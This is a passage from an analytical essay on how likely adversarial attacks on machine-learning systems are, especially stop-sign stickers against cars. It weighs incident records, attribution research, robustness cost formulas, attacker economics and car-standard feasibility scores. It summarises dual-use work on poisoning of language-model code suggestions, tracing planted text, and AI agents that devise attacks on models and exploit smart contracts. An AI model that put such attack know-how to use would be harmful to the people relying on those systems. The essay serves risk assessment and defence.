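| Tampering with training data | Tay, sabotage by labellers | Tay posted racist messages | Realized |
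| Computed perturbation | None | None | Demonstrated |

Someone who copies a model uses gradients to train the new model in the ordinary way, but not to work out an input that makes the original fail. In the remaining cases, the attackers edited a picture, wrote a sentence, put on a mask or mislabelled some data.

Spammers and forgers were using disguise and distortion long before anyone published a gradient-based attack. Planted text and mass querying, however, did move from research into crime. Both suit attackers who know nothing about the model's internals. They need only a place to put some text or an account to query the model, and they can try again with almost no effort or expense if the first attempt fails.

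None of the malicious cases involves a road sign. The closest are the two survey replies about self-driving vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure that there had been an attacker. An engineer who rates observed use separately would therefore have to enter "none known" for both computed stickers and McAfee's strip of tape, even though anyone could apply the tape in a minute.

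## How much the lack of recorded attacks proves

When an engineer enters "none known" for malicious use of stop sign stickers, how much that entry proves depends on how likely it is that an attack would have reached a record the engineer can read. This applies whether the entry is taken as evidence that nobody is attacking signs this way, as some people would read it, or that nobody can, as a few would conclude.

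### What a year without reports is worth

The numbers in this part are invented for illustration. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that attacks of some kind are under way. A year passes and nobody reports one. Let b be the starting belief, and let r be the chance that somebody would notice and report a year of such attacks. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the new belief is

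b × (1 − r) / (b × (1 − r) + 1 − b)

The numerator is the chance that attacks are happening and nobody has reported them. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there are no attacks. With r at 10%, the chance that attacks are happening despite the lack of reports is 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%. With r at 80%, it is 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5%.

| Chance that a year of attacks would come to light | Belief after a silent year, starting from 20% | Belief after a silent year, starting from 2% |
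|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 5% | 0.4% |

As the last column shows, people who distrust the record can't treat poor reporting as evidence that attacks are happening. If someone starts with an estimate of 2%, the fact that nobody is looking for attacks is no reason to raise it.

More silent years should lower the belief further. If each year gives an independent 10% chance of discovery, five silent years would take it from 20% to about 13%. But that independence is doubtful. If nobody inspected road signs for computed patterns last year, probably nobody did the year before either, so five silent years may be little stronger evidence than one.

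The lack of recorded attacks doesn't show that an attack is infeasible, because perhaps nobody has tried it. Suppose the engineer thinks the attack is as likely to be feasible as not. If it is feasible, there is a 20% chance that someone will try it this year, and a 10% chance that an attempt will come to light. The chance of a report is then only 2%, so a year without one lowers the engineer's estimate that the attack is feasible from 50% to 49.5%. Even if 80% of attempts came to light, the estimate would fall only to 46%. An afternoon of tests on the car should change it more.

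### Where attacks drop out of the record

An attack enters the public record only if someone notices that the system failed, suspects an attacker rather than a fault, and tells someone who will publish it. Many failures probably go unnoticed, because a fooled model gives an ordinary answer, often with high confidence.

Practitioners also rarely suspect an attack. In the 2022 survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, only 28.7% said they knew about adversarial machine learning. Six of the replies that called evasion a relevant threat added that it wasn't a security issue, and one attributed it to possible overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. Two respondents doubted that anybody had caused their self-driving vehicles' errors. They may well have been right, but people whose vehicles had been attacked could have given the same answer.

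Companies that discover an attack seldom have to tell the public. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?* that under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities. The researchers compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. All of these incidents were already in public databases, so the figure doesn't show how many stay secret. The filings are also meant for investors, and many of the incidents would not have mattered to them. Still, an engineer can't count on companies to disclose attacks voluntarily.

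Some known attacks are reported privately. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that MITRE set up in 2024, through which trusted contributors exchange anonymised data on AI incidents. Members of such a scheme can draw a stronger conclusion from a lack of recorded attacks than outsiders can.

The handful of results that Apruzzese's team got when they searched the AI Incident Database for evasion is weak evidence that evasion is rare. Public databases depend on press coverage and voluntary submissions, and lack robust ways to take in technical evidence, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media to the AI Incident Database, and that almost all the reports are in English. The database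 also collects cases of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, which a spam picture that slips past a filter may not cause. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes "systemic underreporting" and treats even a database that overcounts some incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

Records of a related kind of attack suggest how incomplete coverage can be. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 cyberattacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI, as opposed to attacking it. Only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. If most known cases were reported by a single publisher, many others probably went unreported, though the small overlap is partly because each security company sees only its own customers. The site includes a caveat that its counts show "what got noticed and written up".

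Still, 289 cases is a lot, and 177 of them date from 2026. Security companies and model providers look for this kind of attack and publish what they find. They also look for text planted in malware, and Cisco's researchers have collected 84 samples. No comparable industry inspects road signs for attacks.

### Tracing how an input was made

Even with the altered input, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the attacker computed it. Apruzzese and colleagues called making this distinction "extremely difficult today" for their phishing pages, and thought the only way to be certain was to ask the attacker. They suggested that digital forensics might eventually help. Research on the problem has reported some impressive figures, but mostly under conditions that investigators rarely have.

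Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained a neural network to identify the method used to alter a picture. They used five attack methods, four of them at four strengths each, which gave 17 possible answers. The network was right 99.4% of the time when given the exact alteration (the altered picture minus the original), but only about 55% of the time when given just the altered picture, which is what an investigator usually has.

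To close this gap, they estimated the alteration by saving the altered picture as a JPEG, which tends to strip out fine detail, and subtracting the result from the altered picture. From the difference, the network identified the method correctly 85% of the time. Accuracy fell to 72% when they added four weaker versions of one attack.

Every picture in this test came from one of the 17 computed attacks. The network can only assign a picture to one of those attacks, so it would do the same with a logo that a phisher blurred by hand. Apruzzese's team therefore could not use it to answer their question. Nicholson and Emanuele did not test the network on unknown methods or on attackers who try to disguise theirs.

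An earlier classifier did allow for unaltered pictures. In a test reported in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021), it labelled about 86% of them correctly and took the rest for attacks. That error rate is far too high for a search, because if one picture in a thousand were an attack, an analyst would face about 136 false alarms for each real attack.

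Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tried to identify the kind of model an attacker had used to prepare an attack. In a real case, this could show whether the attacker had a surrogate. Their network had to identify three design features of the model, each with three possible values, so guessing would get each one right a third of the time.

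| How the attack was computed | Given the exact alteration | Given an estimate of it | Given the picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 96.9% | 94.2% | 78.8% |
| Repeated steps that keep the change small (CW) | 96.7% | 64.5% | 35.4% |
| Gradient estimated from queries (NES) | 83.3% | 58.9% | 40.8% |
| Random search (Square) | 44.4% | 44.1% | 38.9% |

The method works best on crude attacks by someone with full access to a model. The figures for random search are low because that kind of attack depends least on the model's internals. An outsider attacking a car needs an attack that transfers easily between models, and Yao and colleagues found that such attacks are also hard to trace because the models' gradients are so similar.

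There is also a limit that better tools may not remove. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an attacker by three things: what they know about the model (K), which changes they are able to make (C) and what they want (O). The attack is the change α, among those that C allows, that does most for O according to K:

α = arg max g(K, x, α), over the changes that C allows

where x is the original input and g measures how far the result serves O. They proved that for linear models, which add up weighted inputs, any observed attack fits many attackers. Fix any two of the three, and there is some value of the third that makes the same attack the best choice. For instance, a fraudster who overstates only his income on a loan application may know that income carries the most weight. He may equally know nothing about the model and have found income the easiest thing to fake.

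This matters for the rating, because the car standard gives points for inside knowledge, and the attack alone may not reveal whether the attacker had any. Even so, Choi and colleagues could nearly always find a hypothetical attacker who would have made the same attacks, and defences built against that attacker gave 90% to 100% of the improvement possible with knowledge of the real one. With somewhat more complicated models, they could also often work out the attacker's real abilities and aims.

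Other tools help only once someone is suspicious. *TracLLM* (2025) describes how to trace a language model's wrong answer back to planted text, but a user, a developer or some other check has to spot the wrong answer first. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) similarly describes how to trace malicious code suggestions to poisoned training files, and its method held up against two attacks designed to defeat it. *NeuroTrace* (2026) presents a detector that examines the activity inside a model as it processes an input, but the detector is slow enough that the paper recommends it mainly for audits and investigations after the event. These tools could help investigators correctly identify more of the attacks that people notice, but would do little for attacks that nobody notices.

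### A phishing filter and a car

The commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese's team studied is monitored more closely than most systems, but analysts had to review only the pages it could not clearly classify, less than 5% of those it processed in a month.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a phisher puts up 100 computed pages. The detector passes 95 with high confidence and gives uncertain results for five. Researchers examine half of the uncertain pages, as Apruzzese's team did. If they recognise a computed page 5% of the time, they have about a 12% chance of identifying at least one, and finding none lowers a 20% belief only to 18%. If they recognise a computed page 50% of the time, the chance is 76%, and finding none lowers the belief to about 6%. If they examined all the uncertain pages but still recognised computed ones only 5% of the time, the chance would rise from 12% to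 only 23%.

A company that detects phishing also gets evidence from people who complain that their passwords were stolen. The company can then look up how its detector scored the phishing page, although that won't establish how the phisher made it.

By the same rule, the search of Chinese social media pictures is much stronger evidence, because its software had caught 98% of the test attacks. If it would find real campaigns equally often, finding none would lower a 20% belief that the collection contained such a campaign to about half of one per cent. This applies only to attacks that make barely visible changes to pictures in that collection.

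For a car that misses a stop sign, r is probably close to zero. The car can't flag a sign it failed to detect unless its map shows one there, and an attentive driver may brake without noticing that the display didn't show the sign. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a year of sticker attacks leads to a crash or a complaint, a 50% chance that somebody then examines the sign, a 20% chance that they recognize the stickers as more than graffiti, and a 50% chance that they make it public. Multiplying these gives 1.5%, so a year with no recorded attacks would lower a 20% belief that such attacks are happening to 19.8%.

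How much the lack of recorded attacks proves depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wanted to cause deaths would have to succeed often, and several crashes at one junction would lead investigators to check the sign. The lack of records is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has run a long, successful campaign against stop signs, but it is hardly any evidence about whether people have put stickers on signs and given up when cars still stopped.

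### How long criminals took elsewhere

Even a complete record would include only attacks that have already begun. Other fields give some idea of how long criminals may take to adopt a published attack.

The car industry has its own example in keyless entry. The car sends out a weak radio signal that reaches a metre or two. If the key picks it up, the key answers over a longer range, and the car unlocks because only a nearby key should have received the signal. In *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (2011), Francillon, Danev and Capkun got around this by holding one antenna near the door handle and another near the key, and passing the car's signal between them by cable or radio. The key then answered as if it were beside the car. Strong encryption made no difference, since they never had to read the messages.

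The researchers tested nine car models and one add-on system, from eight manufacturers in all, and concluded that the attack was practical. The equipment cost $100 to $1,000, and the attack worked with the key up to 8 metres from the second antenna.

Footage of thieves doing the same thing emerged in 2017. They took a Mercedes from outside a house in Solihull, England, in one minute, and police believed it was the first such theft caught on camera, according to BBC News' *Mercedes 'relay' box thieves caught on CCTV in Solihull*. Thieves had very likely used the method before. Owners nearly always report a stolen car, so the earlier thefts would have been recorded, but a car's disappearance overnight doesn't show how the thief opened it.

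In 2022/23, offenders manipulated the signal from a remote locking device in 40% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales, according to survey figures in The Independent. That figure includes methods other than relaying. In April 2026, NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft* reported that police chiefs thought devices for manipulating these signals had played a part in most of the UK's recent vehicle thefts. Possessing such a device without a legitimate purpose is now an offence there.

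Criminals adopted an attack on payment cards much faster. Researchers published it in 2010, using a bulky circuit board, and about 40 forged cards turned up in 2011, according to *When organized crime applies academic results*. Each forgery contained a chip from a stolen card and a second chip that sat between it and the shop's payment terminal. The fraud came to light when French banks noticed that a dozen cards stolen in France were being used in Belgium, according to Ferradi's presentation of the same name. Road signs have no equivalent of bank records to reveal an attack. Investigators then X-rayed the forged cards and analysed their electrical behaviour to find out how they worked (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015).

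Forged certificates are a less reassuring precedent. A certificate is a signed file used to verify a website or program, and the signature covers a short code that a hash function computes from the file. If someone can make two files with the same code, the signature on one is valid for the other. In 2008 researchers used this weakness in an old hash function, MD5, to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. In 2012 investigators discovered that Flame, a spyware program probably built by a state, used a forged Microsoft certificate that relied on the same weakness. Flame had been in use since about 2010, so the lack of recorded attacks in 2011 did not mean that there were none.

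In that case the cryptographer Marc Stevens showed from the certificate itself that the forgers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. Publication may therefore have had little to do with their success.

| Attack | Publication | First known malicious use | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card with a second chip | 2010 | 2011 | Stolen cards in use abroad |
| Keyless relay | 2011 | Filmed in 2017, probably earlier | A security camera |
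| Certificate forged through MD5 | 2008 | About 2010, discovered in 2012 | Analysis of spyware |

### Published attacks that criminals left alone

Precedents like these make publication look more dangerous than it usually is, because people remember the attacks that spread. Most software flaws with public exploit code have no recorded attack. Even some famous demonstrations led to few or no known attacks. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep on a motorway from miles away through its mobile phone connection, but no criminal is publicly known to have done the same to a moving car. Spectre, a 2018 attack that lets one program read another's secrets through side effects in the processor, has rarely been reported in malicious use.

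The evidence that criminals ignored these attacks is the lack of recorded cases. That evidence is weaker for Spectre, which leaves nothing in ordinary logs, than for car hijacking, which would be hard to overlook.

One difference between attacks that spread and attacks that don't is how widely a single piece of work can be reused. The relay worked on all ten systems in the 2011 tests without being adapted to each model, while Miller and Valasek spent a long time studying the electronics of one vehicle. Another difference is how long the weakness stays open. The Jeep's maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days of the news, but the relay exploited the basic design of keyless entry, and the measures owners could take at once also disabled the feature. Thieves could also buy a relay device instead of building one, which the British ban is meant to stop. Skill doesn't explain which attacks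 spread, since the card forgers had to fit two chips into one piece of plastic and the builders of Flame did original mathematics. Profit matters too, but it doesn't explain why relay theft took years to become common, since cars were worth stealing all along.

By these standards, stickers that hide a stop sign look more like the Jeep attack than the relay. They worked on only one car model, and nobody is known to sell them. The posters that made cars display a false speed limit are closer to the relay, because the same method worked on both cars tested. The sticker experiment dates from 2017, and the nine years since then without a recorded crime are already longer than the gap between the relay paper and the Solihull film, but the posters date only from 2025.

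## Whether attackers have reason to use these attacks

Whether anyone will put computed stickers on a stop sign depends partly on the other ways to achieve the same goal. Critics of published attacks expect attackers to choose the cheapest method, which they think rarely involves gradients. Raff and colleagues make this argument most fully, in their paper examining eight supposedly real-world cases. The paper, revised for a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, includes a formula for when a company should pay for a defence.

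### Easier ways to do the same harm

Raff and colleagues think attacks that require full knowledge of a model are mostly impractical, because anyone with that much access has simpler options. For example, researchers have shown that altering a medical scan can change a computer's diagnosis of cancer, but someone who can get at the scan unnoticed could more easily alter the patient's record. Malware authors can disguise their programs without knowing anything about machine learning, by using "packing" tools that scramble a file's contents. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar argument about glasses designed to fool face recognition. An intruder who also has to get past a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both the guard and the software.

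For an average company, Raff and colleagues rated nine combinations of attack and attacker's knowledge:

| Attack | Attacker sees only answers | Attacker knows some details | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Copying a model or extracting its data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

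"Solvable" means that a company can limit the attack by other means, such as adding randomness to the model's answers. "Realistic" means that a robust model, one trained to resist adversarial examples, would be an important defence.

These ratings are the team's own judgement, and some don't suit every case. The workers who sabotaged their labelling because they feared automation carried out a poisoning attack, which was the easiest route for them. The last column also doesn't suit products that customers can take apart. Raff and colleagues accept this for Cylance's antivirus program, and they consider a robust model one of its few workable defences. A car's sign reader is similar, because an attacker can buy the car.

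### When a defence pays for itself

A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. An error on an ordinary input costs cₙ, and a successful attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack beats the ordinary model. In their equation, the robust model handles an attack as well as it handles any other input. The average costs per input are then

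ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The robust model's extra mistakes on ordinary inputs cost cₙ(1 − p)z. The attacks it stops save cₐp(A − z). It breaks even when these are equal:

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to z = A × p. If the non-robust model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

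Equal costs are often unrealistic, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A bank that approves a bad loan by mistake can often recover some of the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. Solving the break-even equation for z gives the general case:

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

The paper prints an intermediate step as pcₐz + cₙ = p(cₐA + cₙz), but the second term on the left should be cₙz. With equal costs, the printed version reduces to A × p = 1, which would require a perfect model and nothing but attacks. The published result for equal costs is correct, so the error affects only readers who use the printed equation with unequal costs.

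The corrected formula gives these limits for a model that is 95% accurate:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
| 0.1% | 0.095 points | 0.94 points | 8.6 points |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 points | 0.095 points | 0.94 points |

When attacks are rare, the loss of accuracy worth accepting to defend against them depends roughly on the share of attacks multiplied by their relative harm. An attack that is a tenth as common but ten times as harmful justifies about the same loss of accuracy.

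In Google's work on Gmail's file router, training on adversarial examples lowered the router's 99% accuracy by more than nine points. If a successful attack did as much harm as an ordinary mistake, that training would have been worthwhile only if more than one file in 11 was an attack. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm, about one file in 1,000 would have been enough.

Robust models also cost more to train. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at $40 to $100,000, and say that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. If D is the extra training cost per input and every error costs c, the robust model pays when c(A × p − z) is greater than D. (The paper's equation for this step has a minus sign where it needs a plus, but again the equal-cost result is right.)

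Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million, each error costs $10, and the robust model loses half a point of accuracy in the 95% and 1% example. The robust model then saves 4.5 cents per input, so it must process about 22 million inputs to recover the extra training cost. A large mail service would handle that many quickly, but a small lender probably never would. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building a robust model, and this calculation supports that advice for companies that handle few inputs.

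### The number nobody has measured

The results depend heavily on p, but Raff and colleagues had no measurements of it, so they entered it in their grid as "low", "medium" or about zero. Records of observed attacks should provide a value, but p must count only attacks that the robust model would stop.

The search of Chinese social media found that about one picture in 930 was an advertisement altered to get past filters. If missing one were 100 times as bad as an ordinary error, it would be worth lowering a filter's accuracy from 95% to about 86% to stop them all. But the advertisers had altered their pictures by hand, and training a filter on faint computed changes would not necessarily help it catch those. The search found no faint computed changes, so on that evidence a filter built to resist them was not worth any loss of accuracy.

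Protecting road-sign readers against attacks may or may not be worth the lost accuracy. If stickers affect one in ten million sightings of a stop sign, and making the sign reader robust lowers its accuracy from 95% to 94%, the change is worthwhile only if an attack does over 100,000 times as much damage as an ordinary error. If stickers affect one in 100 million sightings, an attack must do over a million times as much. Most ordinary errors do almost no damage when a driver is paying attention, and a fatal crash costs millions, so neither ratio is absurd. The record of attacks on signs is too limited to distinguish between these two rates.

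Raff and colleagues suggest that companies regularly check a random sample of the model's answers, which puts a limit on p. If a company checks 3,000 inputs and finds no successful attacks, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one input in 1,000 is a successful attack. Every successful attack is also an error, so the sample's error rate sets an upper limit even if the checkers can't tell attacks from accidents. This works for a spam filter, but a carmaker would have to check about 30 million sightings to be equally confident that the rate is below one in ten million.

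### Attackers who change method

The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers respond to defences. Raff and colleagues concede that if a company improves only its conventional security and its model's accuracy, adversarial attacks will eventually become the "lowest-effort attack vector". They recommend including robustness in the long-term plan, though it is unclear how soon attackers would switch.

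Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, studied the timing of such switches for software flaws. Their attackers aim at large numbers of machines and pay a high fixed cost for each new exploit. An old exploit keeps earning money until owners have patched their machines. After time t, the number of machines it still reaches is

N × θ × e^(−λt)

where N is the number of machines, θ is the share that had the flaw, and λ is the rate at which owners fix it. The attacker should build a new exploit only when the machines it adds would bring in more than it costs. Attackers of this kind should therefore use only one flaw per software version, prefer simple ones and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec supported these predictions. In an earlier version, Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse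 Attacker Model*, found that an exploit typically lasted two years before attackers replaced it.

By this reasoning, the advertisers on Chinese social media had no reason to compute attacks. Even the best filter missed most of their altered pictures, so blurring and covering still worked. The lack of computed attacks in the record could mean that such attacks didn't work, or that they worked well but the advertisers didn't need them yet.

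Allodi and colleagues exclude attackers who choose a particular target and have the resources to tailor an attack to it. They also point out that criminals who attack chip payment cards update their methods quickly. For example, forged cards appeared a year after the research.

Phishers seem likely to have easy ways past detectors for some time. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) assigned points to the changes a phisher could make to a website. A change that takes a day, such as getting a free security certificate, counted as one point, and changes that take weeks, such as building up a history of visitors, counted as four or more. The study used a public collection of 11,055 sites, each described by 30 features. For 300 phishing sites that four different detectors had all caught, the researchers searched for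 the changes with the fewest total points that would get each site accepted.

The median cost was two points for all four detectors, from the simplest to the most complex. Depending on the detector, 82% to 96% of the changes involved just three features. A better model barely raised the phisher's costs if it relied on features that are cheap to change. Removing such features helped only when the researchers removed all the important ones. Their search used no gradients, but it queried the detector about every candidate. A real phisher usually can't do that, so real attacks would cost somewhat more.

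Attackers sometimes have no easier method. The researchers who attacked Gmail thought it was easier to compute changes that would mislead its file router than to disguise malware from a specialised scanner. A criminal with the same malware would have faced the same choice.

Raff and colleagues themselves misjudged the cost of model theft. In their 2025 revision, they still called it unrealistic, citing OpenAI's GPT, although volunteers had reproduced much of GPT and released the result for free within a year. If the US agencies' account is right, rival companies had already been copying American language models for months by the time of the revision.

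Raff and colleagues were right that copying a model has to take obviously less effort than building one. But building a leading model had become very expensive, while its owner sold answers cheaply. With up-to-date prices, the argument that attackers take the cheapest route therefore predicts the copying. Raff and colleagues also suggested that sellers look for customers whose requests don't match who they claim to be, such as someone who claims to be in France but never translates to or from French. Buying through resellers, as the accused companies reportedly did, makes such checks harder.

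### Who would want to fool a car

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for attackers who want money:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and building the attack

Attackers would make almost no profit from stickers that hide a stop sign. Nobody pays them when a car misses a sign, and someone staging a crash to claim insurance could just not brake. Cheaper stickers wouldn't make the attack worthwhile, because even a small cost would exceed what it earns.

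People also attack computers out of curiosity, for ideological or national security reasons, or to disrupt a service or steal secrets. For example, in the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis, and the cars stopped until somebody removed the cones. This took no computation or knowledge of the cars' software.

The cones suited the activists, who wanted to stop the cars and draw attention to them. Hiding a stop sign would have made the cars more dangerous to people on the street, whom the activists wanted to protect. Their choice is therefore good evidence about protesters, but we can learn little from it about people who want to cause a crash.

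Someone who wanted to kill a particular passenger would find the stickers unreliable. The car would have to be a susceptible model, its driver would have to miss the junction, and another vehicle would have to be crossing at that moment. The only advantage is that the crash might look like a software fault. Gilmer and colleagues list deniability as one reason an attacker might prefer a subtle change, though they don't think it is usually essential.

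A state might value deniability more, and the argument that attackers will choose the cheapest route is weakest for states. Raff and colleagues name governments as a special case because hostile states can pursue many kinds of attack at once, so they don't have to choose the cheapest. Stickers still have a serious drawback for a state that wants widespread disruption, since somebody has to put them up one junction at a time. A remotely exploitable flaw like the one in the Jeep would suit that purpose better because it can affect a whole fleet.

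Raff and colleagues treat banks as another special case, because a successful fraud pays so well. Hospitals also use models to detect fraud, but criminals mostly attack hospitals with ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. An adversarial attack would take more effort than ransomware and earn less.

Curiosity may be the most likely motive for putting computed stickers on a real sign. The argument that attackers choose the easiest method doesn't apply to someone who finds the computation interesting or wants a video of a car running a stop sign. Allodi and colleagues count admiration on hacker forums as a form of revenue. Someone with these motives may intend no harm, but the stickers could still make another car miss the sign.

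### AI agents and the price of skill

AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task with little supervision, could make all these attacks cheaper. Carlini and colleagues tested language models on half a million emails from Enron, an American energy company. The best model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as conventional software. It cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50, so an attacker would gain from using it if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. The researchers expect such tools to make it profitable to attack software with few users. Attackers have mostly ignored this software because an exploit for 10,000 users costs more than a thousandth as much as one for ten million. An attack on the sign reader of a single car model would also have few targets, though the attacker would still need a way to profit from it.

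Agents can now do part of the work of attacking machine learning models. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the descriptions and code of 75 defences against adversarial examples, 51 published by researchers and 24 written as teaching exercises, and asked them to break each one. In the conference version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 13% of the time on the researchers' defences, and its successor Claude Opus 4 succeeded 30% of the time. Today's models are much more capable. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods.

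In all these tests the agents had full access to the target and could measure their success immediately. An attacker targeting a carmaker's secret model has neither advantage. Carlini and colleagues also warn that research code is not representative of the code in products.

Agents can already make money by attacking software. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested them on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The agents developed exploits worth $4.6 million in all for contracts that criminals had exploited only after the models' training data ended. In simulated network attacks, agents greatly reduced the cost of expert labour but were often unreliable and still needed expert supervision, according to *Autonomous Adversary* (2026).

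Criminals have started to use AI tools. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored how much concern each deserved. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score.

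In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) reached a different conclusion about skill from logs that attackers had left on their computers. Novices produced malicious programs that worked but did little, while experts built sophisticated ones. The two findings are compatible, because a score for concern doesn't measure how good the resulting program is. Biasini's result is more relevant to a feasibility rating. It suggests that an analyst shouldn't assume a layman with an AI agent can carry out an expert attack.

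The banned accounts can't show whether anyone is using AI to compute adversarial examples. Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose activities they could match to MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, and all 13,873 actions they recorded fitted it. Matching the same accounts to ATLAS would be more informative. The companies that sell the models could do this regularly, because they can see the requests and, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), attackers mostly use closed models.

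Cheaper labour also doesn't necessarily favour computed attacks. An agent that can write a gradient-based attack can also produce a thousand restyled phishing pages. In the 2021 phishing contest, the team that used the fewest queries may have put in the most labour, and agents would make that kind of manual work much cheaper. Agents could also help build the tool for varied attacks, which Konstantin Berlin considered the main expense, whether or not the tool uses gradients. Attackers will switch to computed attacks only if these become cheaper than the alternatives, and so far there is no evidence that they have.

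AI agents would save an attacker less work in attacking a stop sign than in attacking a mail filter. The code for computing the stickers has been public for years, so much of the remaining work is testing them on the road, which still takes a person and a car of the right model.

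## Three attacks rated under each view

The car standard gives no points for motive, so anyone who uses it has to express a view about laboratory attacks through scores for effort. Breier and Hou reproduce the standard's example points for the attack potential method:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
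| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several made to order 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The largest jump in the table is in elapsed time, where going from one month to six adds 13 points. That lowers the grade of any attack not already graded very low. The size of the jump is also disputable. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), which follows the older standard for IT products, gives 10 points for up to six months instead of 17.

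Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, so the score depends on whether the analyst is scoring the first researcher or someone repeating the work. In Breier and Hou's example, an electromagnetic pulse that makes a car's computer accept altered software scores 27 (very low) for the first attacker but 11 (high) for a car's owner who follows the published procedure. Smart card evaluators avoid the problem by scoring discovery and repetition separately. Breier and Hou would score repetition, unless evidence shows that the groundwork must be redone for each unit. They wrote this rule for hardware attacks and say that attacks on sensors need their own interpretation.

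The examples below use three imaginary raters:

- The demonstration rater takes the best published result as proof and scores somebody repeating it.
- The record rater counts only what malicious attackers have done. Without such a case, this rater assumes that an attacker must do the research from scratch. (Some people with this view would just write "very low".)
- The two-value rater scores the effort of attacking the product in question, taking failed experiments into account, and records observed use separately.

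Every score is a judgement, and another analyst could defend a different one.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Suppose the car is a new model that reads stop signs, and nobody has tested it against stickers.

| Factor | Demonstration rater | Record rater | Two-value rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 4 |
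| **Total** | **5, high** | **35, very low** | **15, medium** |
| Observed use | Not considered | None known | None known |

The demonstration rater relies on the test in which two designs fooled a production car in every run. A proficient programmer can compute and print a known design within a week. Wang and colleagues used public surrogate models, so the attacker needs no inside knowledge. A printer is standard equipment. All three raters give one point for opportunity, because the sign is unguarded but the attacker needs a moment when nobody is watching.

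The record rater allows six months for an expert to develop the attack, and adds points for confidential knowledge because critics doubt that outsiders can carry it out without the maker's machine-learning model. The attacker also needs the right type of car for testing, which this rater counts as specialised equipment. Without the points for knowledge the total is still 28, so this rater's grade is the same whether or not the attacker needs confidential knowledge.

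The two-value rater accepts that public surrogates can work but expects the attacker to try several designs on the right car, which could take a month. The score for expertise is 6 because Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks with advice from the attacks' inventors.

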